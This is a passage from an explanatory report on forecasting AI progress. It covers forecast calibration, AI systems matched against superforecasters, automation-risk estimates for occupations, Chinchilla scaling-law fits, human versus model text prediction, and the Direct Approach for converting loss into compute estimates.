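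Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. OpenAI raised them in all three areas that it kept, to which respondents had given probabilities of 60% (cybersecurity), 65% (autonomy) and 30% (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats). Many respondents had doubted that a model could give novices meaningful help with such weapons. The three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

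Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified contained it, as did 77% for FrontierMath, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. The benchmark ranges were close to well calibrated, though all the ranges for a benchmark were checked against a single outcome.

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts for 2025 than the rest, but were about as accurate. Epoch AI points out that people can agree on next year's benchmark results and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, because they disagree about how much the benchmarks matter.

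Still, the AI Digest respondents did better on FrontierMath than LEAP, a panel selected for eminence. Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and forecast 32% by the end of 2026, more than most panelists expected. The AI Digest respondents had earlier forecast, correctly, 40% by the end of 2025. They had probably followed AI news more closely than the average economist or policy specialist. They were also enthusiastic about AI and expected fast progress, so their forecasts might have been less accurate in a slow year.

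### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Todd compared the forecasts of several groups with eighteen months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that experts had underestimated it less, and that only company leaders had overestimated it, slightly. His evidence includes the two benchmarks on which the panel did badly, revenue, and use at work. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters thought that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Forecasters correctly predicted no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

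Todd took part in the contest he is grading, and he chose which results to discuss. He had argued in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence might well arrive by 2030, so a finding that most people were too cautious favors his view. But he reports his own failures in detail. Of the five formal forecasts he scores, three outcomes fell within his stated ranges and two came much sooner than he expected. He attributes this partly to uncertainty about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He also says he misjudged how benchmark scores grow, since a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. Anyone can check his benchmark and revenue figures against public records.

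The verdict on company leaders is harder to check because they made loose public statements, while the panelists gave numbers for fixed dates. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen. At the upper end, that is three times as long as predicted, which is more than "a little". Many of their boldest predictions, of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, are not yet due.

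More generally, any scorecard drawn up this early is biased towards finding that forecasts were too low. A forecast that AI will reach 75% by 2030 can be proved too low in 2026, but it can't be proved too high until 2030. The AI Digest survey avoids this bias because all its questions had the same deadline. Its forecasts were too high on some questions and too low on others.

The results also depend on which subjects the questions cover. Forecasters like benchmarks because they give a clear number, and researchers keep improving models on the tasks that benchmarks measure. Neither the panel's benchmark questions nor Todd's list includes anything like the laundry and video-game milestones on which AI researchers had been too optimistic. The results support the claim that forecasters underestimated AI in mathematics, programming and revenue, but they don't justify assuming that AI will master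 every task sooner than experts predict.

### When the forecaster is an AI

In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of the best language models at general forecasting. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger quoted the statistician Nate Silver, who had guessed that models would catch up in 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who had guessed one to two. By July 2026, several AI systems had statistically matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting ability.

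The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of questions. A program generates half of the questions from data on conflicts, economics, share prices and Wikipedia, and the rest come from prediction markets and similar websites. The top AI system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear about 41% of the time, so equal accuracy is plausible but not proven.

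Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems that faced different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with a fixed set of old human forecasts. Good Judgment manages the pool of superforecasters, so it has a stake in the matter, but the institute lists the same limitation and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, adds that forecasters are shown the current market price on the market questions. None of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, reliably beat that price. A system could therefore do well on those questions largely by copying the price.

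In Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by a negligible 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, losing to the professionals by 12 points, which shows that the benefit of combining forecasts depends on whose forecasts are included.

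None of this establishes that AI systems can forecast AI. ForecastBench's automatic questions come from sources with little bearing on what a new model will be able to do. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance to AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published its solution to one in September. A single miss is weak evidence, but Alexander writes that the best forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year, and calls the field an anomaly where methods that work elsewhere fail. An AI system that only matches superforecasters on this subject is matching people who gave a 9.7% chance to an outcome that occurred.

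## Have forecasts about whole occupations come true?

The best-known forecast about jobs is that computers could take over 47% of American employment. It comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the chance that computers could fully automate each of 702 occupations. Other researchers soon applied their estimates to countries from Finland to South Africa.

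### How 70 judgments became 47% of jobs

Frey and Osborne, working with a group of machine-learning researchers, started with 70 occupations they felt confident about. They read the job descriptions in O*NET, a US government database, and marked each occupation 1 if computers could do all of its tasks and 0 if not. According to *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019), they marked 37 of the 70 as automatable.

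To cover the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne used nine O*NET ratings of what a job demands, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. They chose these to represent three things that machines did badly: handling objects in cluttered places, creative work and social interaction. A classifier, which is a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples, turned the nine ratings into a single score f for each occupation, and then into a probability:

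P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)).

A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 0.85 gives 70%, the level at which Frey and Osborne called an occupation "high risk". In 2010, 47% of American workers were in high-risk occupations.

They tested the classifier 100 times by training it on half of the 70 labels and checking it against the other half. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the automatable one higher about 89% of the time. This shows that the experts had labelled occupations consistently, but not that their labels were right, because the test compared their judgments only with each other. The classifier's estimates also contradicted some of the labels. It gave waiters, labelled not automatable, a 94% probability of being automatable, and surveyors, labelled automatable, 38%.

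Frey and Osborne themselves added the horizon, "perhaps a decade or two", when they interpreted the classifier's results. The experts had considered what "state of the art" equipment could do given enough data, and nobody asked them to name a year. Frey and Osborne also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the likeliest occupations automated first, although a 90% chance that a job is automatable doesn't indicate when it will be automated.

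Their estimate covers what the technology could do, not whether employers would adopt it, and they were clear that they were not predicting job losses. They list cheap labour, regulation and public resistance as reasons employers might not use it. Newspapers and politicians often left out these caveats.

Coelli and Borland find more basic problems. The 70% cut-off for high risk is arbitrary, and the share of workers above the cut-off falls from 64% if it is set at 50% to 31% if it is set at 90%. The experts marked accountants as fully automatable, although the job includes interviewing staff and interpreting a company's results. The assumption that data would be available also left out part of many jobs, since skilled workers often have to collect information. And the model gave higher probabilities of automation to jobs that need more manual dexterity, even though dexterity was supposed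 to be an obstacle to automation.

### Why later estimates were lower

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, put the American figure at 9% instead of 47%. They argued that technology replaces tasks rather than occupations, and that people with the same job title do different work, so they used a survey in which workers described their own tasks. They found that many people in "high-risk" occupations spent part of their time on things that are hard to automate, such as dealing with others face to face. Hyee, writing for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reports a later estimate of 10% for the United States and 14% on average across countries.

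Coelli and Borland think most of the gap between 47% and 9% comes from the data, not from a disagreement about technology. The survey of workers sorted them into only 39 broad occupational groups. If half the jobs in a group have a 95% risk and half have a 5% risk, a method that cannot tell them apart will give them all about 50%, and none will pass the 70% cut-off. Arntz and colleagues also fitted their model to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, which depend on the same 70 labels, so the 9% estimate is not an independent check.

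### What happened to the high-risk jobs

Three studies have compared employment in occupations at high risk of automation with employment in other occupations. One, *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021), covered 21 countries. Another, *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), covered 70 American occupations.

| Study | Place and period | High-risk occupations | Comparison group |
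|---|---|---|---|
| Coelli and Borland | United States, 2013–18 | +7.4% | +10.9% (all others) |
| Georgieff and Milanez | 21 countries, 2012–19 | +6% | +18% (low risk) |
| Broady and colleagues | United States, 2019–24 | −3% | +8% (low risk) |

High-risk occupations did worse in every case, so the ranking had some predictive value. But employment in high-risk occupations still grew in the first two studies, which is hard to reconcile with the popular reading of the 47%. In the American data for 2013–18, the difference between the groups could have been due to chance. Frey and Osborne's full set of probabilities predicted slower growth, but Coelli and Borland found that it added almost nothing to an older, simpler method that sorts jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are manual. Employment in routine office and sales work grew by about 1%, compared with 11 or 12% for other kinds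 of work.

The 2019–24 average can mislead because it counts every occupation equally, however few people work in it. The number of fashion models, an occupation with a 98% risk, rose by 131%. Without them, the average for high-risk occupations would be −6%, the same as for medium-risk occupations. The number of telemarketers, an occupation with a 99% risk, fell by 51%.

Other predictions were badly wrong. Insurance underwriters also had a 99% risk, but their numbers grew by 16.4% between 2013 and 2021, according to ITIF's *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022). The number of personal care aides, whom the model gave a 74% risk, nearly doubled in five years. ITIF, a think tank critical of the forecast, found a weak correlation of 0.26 between an occupation's predicted risk and its job losses.

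Frey and Osborne's 47% can't yet be judged simply right or wrong, because their horizon runs until 2033 and employment is an indirect test of feasibility. Their view of which abilities would limit machines has held up less well. They gave mathematicians a 4.7% risk of automation and writers 3.8%, and thought computers were unlikely to automate highly creative occupations in the coming decades. AI's mathematical results of 2026 don't amount to automating the mathematician's job, but they are in an area where Frey and Osborne expected machines to struggle. Broady and colleagues argue that AI has since weakened all three obstacles. Ten years after the paper, however, Frey said the obstacles would continue to limit automation unless there were major breakthroughs (Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets, say Oxford experts*).

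### Two predictions with deadlines

In autumn 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

It is fair to count the five-year version as correct only if, by autumn 2021, AI could read the full range of scans that radiologists read, and do so more accurately than they could. AI could not do this by then. CheXNet outperformed radiologists in 2017, but only on one disease and one kind of image.

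The ten-year version of Hinton's forecast expired in autumn 2026, and at least his advice about training was wrong over that period too. Mousa reports that American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, and that average pay had risen to $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. One reason is that radiologists spent only about a third of their time reading images, according to a study Mousa cites. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

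On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. He did not specify whose code, but if he meant all new code, the 90% forecast failed. Its deadline was 10 September 2025, and that autumn even Google said that AI generated only about half of its code.

The forecast was more accurate for Anthropic itself. The company reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). That is a year after the deadline, but the share may have passed 90% earlier. Amodei had already said in October 2025 that the prediction had come true within Anthropic. If the forecast is applied only to Anthropic, it came true between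 a month and a year late, which is much closer than most forecasts of this kind.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much of a programmer's job it does. If an engineer writes as much code as before and Claude adds nine times as much, Claude's share is 90% even though it has replaced none of the engineer's work. According to the filing, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, so much of the change is extra code. Anthropic's engineers also increasingly direct and review Claude's work, which is still part of a programmer's job.

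### Truck drivers, shop assistants and surgeons

The 2016 survey of AI researchers asked when machines would be able to replace people in particular occupations. Their 50% dates can be set beside Frey and Osborne's probabilities:

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Researchers' 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 79% | 2027 |
| Retail salesperson | 92% | 2031 |
| Surgeon | 0.4% | 2053 |

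Both methods give much later dates for surgeons than for drivers or shop assistants, but they differ on which of those two comes first. None of the forecast dates has passed yet.

Automation has gone furthest in truck driving. In May 2025 the company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel, though within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. The survey's question covers the whole occupation, and a regular motorway route is the easiest part of it. Drivers also handle city streets, loading bays, bad weather and breakdowns. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of heavy-truck drivers would grow by 4% from 2024 to 2034.

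Retail job counts are a misleading measure of progress in automation. The Bureau counted about 4.5 million retail salespeople in May 2013 and 3.7 million in May 2023, but the number can fall because customers buy online, without any machine learning to serve them in a shop. The researchers themselves became no more confident, and their 50% date in one form of the 2023 survey was 2043.

Autonomous surgery is still limited to laboratory demonstrations. In July 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had carried out one phase of gallbladder removal without human help on eight organs taken from pigs. It succeeded on all eight, but the organs did not bleed or move with breathing, as a living patient's would. The result gives no reason to think the 2053 forecast is too early or too late.

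### Why exposure scores are not forecasts

Since the arrival of chatbots, many researchers have rated occupations by "exposure", meaning how much of a job AI could affect. Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft based one such score on 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant in 2024. An occupation scores highly if people successfully use Copilot for a large share of its activities. Interpreters, writers and customer service staff are near the top, and dredge operators and roofers are near the bottom.

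Such a score has no date and doesn't distinguish between helping a worker and replacing one. Broady and colleagues found that employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 4% between 2019 and 2024, while in the least exposed it fell by about 1%. The score describes how people used AI in the last year of that period, and the pandemic caused much of the change in employment, so these figures don't test the score's predictive power. But they do show that exposure alone determines little, since among the highly exposed occupations, employment of personal financial advisers rose by 29% and employment of interpreters fell by 9%.

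Demand is part of the explanation, because the same exposure to AI can lead to different changes in employment. Suppose AI halves the time needed for half of a job, so that each unit of output takes 25% less labour. If customers buy the same amount, employment falls by 25%. If lower prices lead them to buy a third more, employment stays the same, because 0.75 × 4/3 = 1.

Jobs also change as machines take over parts of them. The Epoch AI researcher who tested AI on three of his own tasks gave an even chance that it would manage all three by about early 2029, but he did not expect to lose his job by then. If AI wrote good podcast questions in advance, for example, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. He warns that forecasters who reduce a job to one activity and predict when AI can do it will tend to name too early a date. Turning exposure into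 a forecast would also require estimates of when AI will be able to do the remaining tasks, whether employers will use it, and how demand will respond.

### What employment data show in 2026

The clearest signs of change concern young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employment. Both results would fit employers keeping their existing staff but recruiting fewer beginners.

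In Canada, by contrast, Statistics Canada found no broad sign that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics's *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). A weak economy alone could produce that pattern, but it would less easily explain why young people in France fared worse in exposed occupations than in others. Exposed industries may have had other problems, though, such as over-hiring during the pandemic.

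## What does a language model's loss measure, and where do people stand on it?

Employment figures show AI's effects only after employers have adopted it, but a language model's loss is available before the model has any users. Developers get this figure as a by-product of training, without examiners or answer keys, because training loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text as long as the model never trains on the same text twice. Loss is also continuous, so it falls a little whenever the model gives slightly more probability to the right words, whereas a model either solves a mathematics problem or fails.

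Forecasters had a further reason to like it, which is that loss falls smoothly and predictably as models grow.

### A formula with five constants

The best-known formula for this comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to learn how best to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more training text. They fitted the results with

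L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to training on limited text for a limited number of steps. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two penalties shrink.

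The analysis implied that DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was too large for the amount of text it had trained on. The team used the same computing power to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

The fitted constants were less reliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training results from a published chart by reading off the position and colour of each dot, then fitted the formula again:

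| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The original team later confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The published paper also rounded β to 0.28, which alone inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical training set. The original confidence intervals were suspiciously narrow, since getting intervals that narrow would take about 600,000 training runs. The changes in A, B and α could be due to chance, but E moved by about four standard errors.

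Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the refitted formula gives it a loss of

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739 nats per token.

More than nine-tenths of this loss is E. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which takes about a hundred times the computing power, the predicted loss is 1.886, only 4% lower. But the part above E, which is the formula's estimate of the KL divergence and what forecasters want to know, falls by more than half, from 0.157 to 0.069 nats. With the original constants, Chinchilla's total loss is similar, 1.921, but the part above E is 0.227, 45% more than with the refit.

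### How far the fits can be trusted

*Skaling* (2026) points out that E is especially hard to estimate because the other constants can shift to compensate for an error in it. Very different sets of constants can therefore fit the same training results almost equally well, but their predictions diverge for larger models.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much forecasts from fitted loss curves can differ. For four published sets of training results, they ran the standard fitting procedure and then searched for other curves that fitted at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the computing power of the largest run. The computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves, depending on the dataset. Better fitting would remove some of this difference, because the standard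 procedure often missed the best fit, but not all of it. On artificial data, two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

Some kinds of error have less effect on E. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the parameter counts used in the fit. Miscounting every model by the same percentage changed A greatly but left E stable, and adding the same number to every count raised E only slightly. These tests all assume that the formula has the right form, but *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists several alternatives.

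### Guessing letters and betting on them

Research on how well people predict text is much older than language models. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a guessing game in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. The player sees the beginning of an unfamiliar passage and guesses the next character, one of 26 letters or a space, until the guess is right, then moves on to the following character. Shannon took his main samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the player knew the previous 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

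The number of guesses only narrows the entropy of English to a range. Suppose a player gets 80% of letters on the first guess and the other 20% on the second. If every letter is an 80–20 choice between two candidates, the entropy is 0.72 bits per letter. If 60% of the letters are certain and the other 40% are 50–50 choices between two candidates, the player's record would be the same, but the entropy would be only 0.4 bits per letter. Shannon's formulas give these two extremes for any record of guesses. With the previous 100 letters known, the limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. He proved the lower limit only for a perfect guesser, although rough calculations persuaded him that it held for people too.

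The game leaves this range because players only rank the letters and never state how confident they are, a difference from language modelling that *Express Your Doubts* (2025) also stresses. Cover and King (1978), in *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English*, had players bet on the next character instead. A stake on the right character paid 27 times its value, so someone who spread their money evenly over all 27 would break even. If a player starts with a capital of 1 and has Sₙ after n characters, the estimate is

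H = (1 − (1/n) log₂₇ Sₙ) × log₂ 27 bits per character.

A player who stakes a fraction b of their capital on the right character multiplies that capital by 27b. The formula therefore equals the average of −log₂ b, which is how researchers calculate a language model's loss. The result is an upper limit on the entropy unless the player knows the true probabilities.

Cover and King concluded that English has about 1.3 bits per character. Their twelve players ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 on the Jefferson biography, and two others scored 1.26 and 1.30 on a psychology book, according to Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii's *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (2019). Ren and colleagues also report that Shannon's only player was his wife. They repeated the guessing game online with 683 people and estimated 1.22 bits by extrapolating to unlimited context. The lowest upper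 limit they measured directly was 1.41. They had also tried the betting version, but most people gave up before finishing.

Comparing these figures with a model's loss requires converting characters to tokens. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek's *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) gives an average of four to five characters per token, and 4.79 for one model on web pages. At 4.79 characters per token, 1.3 bits per character is 6.2 bits per token, or 4.3 nats.

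| | Bits per character | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's limits | 0.6 to 1.3 | 2.0 to 4.3 |
| Cover and King | About 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Ren and colleagues | 1.22 | 4.1 |
| Chinchilla, by the refitted formula | 0.59 | 1.97 |
| E, by the refitted formula | 0.55 | 1.82 |

The comparison is rough because the players saw no punctuation, numerals or lower-case letters, they read different texts from Chinchilla, and Chinchilla divides text into tokens in its own way. But even at four characters per token, Chinchilla's loss would be 0.71 bits per character, little more than half that of Cover and King's players.

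### People against small models

A fairer comparison gives people and models the same text. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) did this in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, using passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In their first experiment, 60 people made 18,530 guesses at the next token and saw the right answer after each one. They were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Every player did worse than GPT-Neo-125M, a model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters. Practice hardly helped. The seven players who each made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, were right 26% to 32% of the time.

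Some of the gap may come from the unusual way models split text into tokens, which the players had not studied. The gap was considerably smaller on tokens that were whole words. Shannon's player did much better, at 80%, but only had to guess single letters. Someone who gets each letter right 80% of the time, independently, would get about 34% of average-length tokens entirely right.

First guesses don't measure loss, so the second experiment estimated people's probabilities. Because nobody can write down a probability for each of 50,000 possible tokens, 54 people were shown a passage and two candidate tokens, the real one and one generated by GPT-2 small. They chose one of eleven probabilities, between 1% and 99%, that a given candidate was the real one. Shlegeris and colleagues concluded from 1,640 answers that people had a higher loss than even GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters.

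The exact human loss remains uncertain. The statistical method tends to underestimate a predictor's loss, so the players' true loss may be higher than the estimate. The interface may have pushed the estimate up, because some players found the scoring confusing and the eleven options limited their precision. Loss also rises sharply when a confident prediction is wrong, so the players' poor calibration probably explains part of their high loss.

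An earlier, widely cited estimate put people well ahead of GPT-3, with a perplexity of about 12 against 20.5. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the 12 to a study in which people rated how human some sentences sounded, rather than predicting text. The researchers then extrapolated from the ratings of weak models to the loss that a human writer would supposedly have.

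When OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, AI could do very little of most people's work, and people still wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 did. Matching human loss therefore cannot be the threshold for human-level performance, and a forecaster who used it as one would have declared that human-level AI had arrived years too early.

A model can be better than people at predicting text without being better at writing it, because a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to assign probabilities to all the plausible ones. Much of a model's advantage in prediction may come from details that don't affect the quality of writing, such as how often rare names occur. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that models may have outpredicted people partly by storing more general knowledge than any person, and notes that a good predictor can still be a poor planner.

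### Is the irreducible loss the entropy of human text?

Matching human writing is a stricter standard than matching human guesses. If a model gave every continuation exactly the probability with which people write it, no judge could tell its output from human writing. Its loss would equal the entropy of the text, which is far below the loss of any person playing Shannon's game. Forecasters who want to use loss to predict a date therefore look for a threshold slightly above that entropy, which they usually estimate with E.

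Hoffmann and colleagues say that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had already equated the two "under plausible assumptions" about unlimited data and computing power. The argument is that successful training shrinks the KL divergence to zero, leaving only the entropy. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) builds a theory on this reasoning and emphasises that the remaining entropy is a property of the data and doesn't depend on the model.

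The sceptical view is that E is only the level at which one family of models, trained in one way on one dataset, appears to stop improving. If those models cannot represent some pattern in language, their KL divergence will level off above zero, and the fitted E will include that shortfall as well as the entropy of the text, because the formula does not separate them.

Long-range patterns are a likely example. Scheibner and colleagues had several language models play Shannon's game and found that the models' loss on web pages kept falling as they saw more of the preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. A model that can read only a short stretch of text misses some of these patterns, so its E will be higher than the entropy for a reader of the whole document.

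A fitted formula can also show a floor where none exists, because slow improvement over a limited range of model sizes is easy to mistake for one. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studied autoencoders, programs that compress a language model's internal signals and then reconstruct them. A large enough autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly, so the researchers expected the loss to have no floor, yet their formula fitted substantially worse without one. They suspect that some of the signal resembles random noise, on which larger autoencoders improve very slowly.

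Differences between datasets are weaker evidence for the sceptics. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the Hoffmann formula to models trained on different collections and got an E of 1.857 for Wikipedia and 1.367 for Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by a language model. Someone who thinks E is entropy would expect such a difference, because some kinds of text are more predictable than others. Scheibner and colleagues, for example, found that poems were harder to predict than web pages. But the difference does mean that human text has no single entropy, so a value of E from general web text may be wrong for scientific papers or legal contracts.

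The sceptics have the better case, since interpreting E as the entropy depends on assumptions that nobody has verified for real models. A measured loss is only an upper bound on the entropy, which could be well below 1.82 nats. In that case, Chinchilla is further from human text than the formula implies. Even if E is the entropy, the gap is so small that E's standard error matters a lot. Moving E by two standard errors in either direction, with Chinchilla's loss held at 1.97, gives a gap of 0.10 to 0.22 nats.

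## How can loss be turned into a date for human-level performance?

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a way to estimate when AI will be able to do research from a gap in loss, such as the 0.10 to 0.22 nats between Chinchilla and human text. They later called this method the Direct Approach. They ask how much of a model's output a judge would have to read to tell it from a human expert's. They then use a scaling law to estimate the computing power needed for this amount to reach the length of a demanding piece of work, and trends in spending and efficiency to estimate the year when a developer could afford it.

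The date is for transformative AI, meaning AI whose wide use would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI, where both authors worked, considered automating science a strong candidate for causing such a change, so scientific papers became the standard example of a demanding task.

### When imitation implies competence

The method assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence". If a model wrote worse programs than human programmers do, a judge could run them, notice the faults and identify the model. A model that no judge can identify must therefore program at least as well as the people it imitates.

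Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the average amount of output a judge needs to see before they can reliably distinguish the model from a human expert. Suppose a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves to tell that a player is a chess program. Hardly any game lasts that long, so the program probably plays at about grandmaster level or better.

A program can match people at a task without imitating them. A Go program, for example, can play unlike any human and still win. The computing power needed for perfect imitation is therefore an upper bound on what the task requires, and less may be enough.

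### Gathering evidence one token at a time

The calculation starts with an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely people and the model each are to write any given token. The judge begins with even odds that a person or the model wrote the text and updates them after each token. If people would write a word 3% of the time in a given position and the model 2%, seeing that word adds ln(3/2) = 0.41 nats of evidence for a human author. A judge who wants to be 90% sure stops when the odds reach 9 to 1 in either direction, which takes ln 9 = 2.20 nats.

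When the text really is human, the average evidence per token is Σ p ln(p/q), the KL divergence, which is also the part of the model's loss above the entropy. A judge who stops at 90% confidence is right nine times in ten, so the average evidence at the stopping point is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats. By a theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald, this total equals the average number of tokens multiplied by the average evidence per token. For any confidence level γ, then,

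tokens needed ≈ (2γ − 1) × ln(γ/(1 − γ)) / KL.

With Hoffmann and colleagues' rounded constants (A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7, β = 0.28), Chinchilla's loss is 0.083 + 0.163 = 0.247 nats above E. An ideal judge would need 1.76/0.247 = 7.1 tokens, or about five words, to be 90% sure, and 18 tokens to be 99% sure. With the refitted constants, the gap is 0.157 nats and the judge would need 11 tokens to be 90% sure.

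No person could identify Chinchilla from five words, so Barnett and Besiroglu add a "slowdown factor". They assume that human judges respond to evidence as an ideal judge would, but more weakly by a constant factor. If the factor is 50, a human judge needs 50 times the ideal judge's 7.1 tokens, or about 360. They regard this as equivalent to a judge who notices only one piece of evidence in 50 but treats it correctly.

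The average evidence per token is the same in both cases, but the stopping points differ. Someone who notices 2% of the evidence and stops at 90% confidence will be right about 90% of the time, after about 360 tokens on average. Someone who notices everything but shrinks it fiftyfold won't stop until the true evidence reaches 110 nats, so they will need about 445 tokens and will almost never be wrong. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, objected that judges who were merely slow could notice this and update faster. That is true of people who shrink the evidence, since they would see that their 90% verdicts were almost always right, but not of people who miss most of it, because they have nothing to correct. It is therefore better to base the calculation on missed evidence.

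### From length to computing power

Suppose a model must pass as human for 20,000 tokens, and judges need 50 times as many tokens as an ideal judge to identify it. The model must then pass as human to an ideal judge for 400 tokens, so the gap has to shrink to 1.76/400 = 0.0044 nats, about 1/56 of Chinchilla's gap.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, so the total is C = 6ND. The cheapest way to reach a given gap is to choose N and D so that αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Here that leaves 0.0020 nats for the model's limited size and 0.0024 for its limited training text:

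N = (406.4/0.0020)^(1/0.34) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁵ parameters

D = (410.7/0.0024)^(1/0.28) ≈ 5 × 10¹⁸ tokens

C = 6ND ≈ 10³⁵ operations.

Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ operations, so this is roughly 200 billion times as much. The estimates for other lengths, still with a slowdown of 50, are:

| Length to pass as human | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 4 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁶ |
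| 5,600 tokens (an average scientific paper) | 3 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
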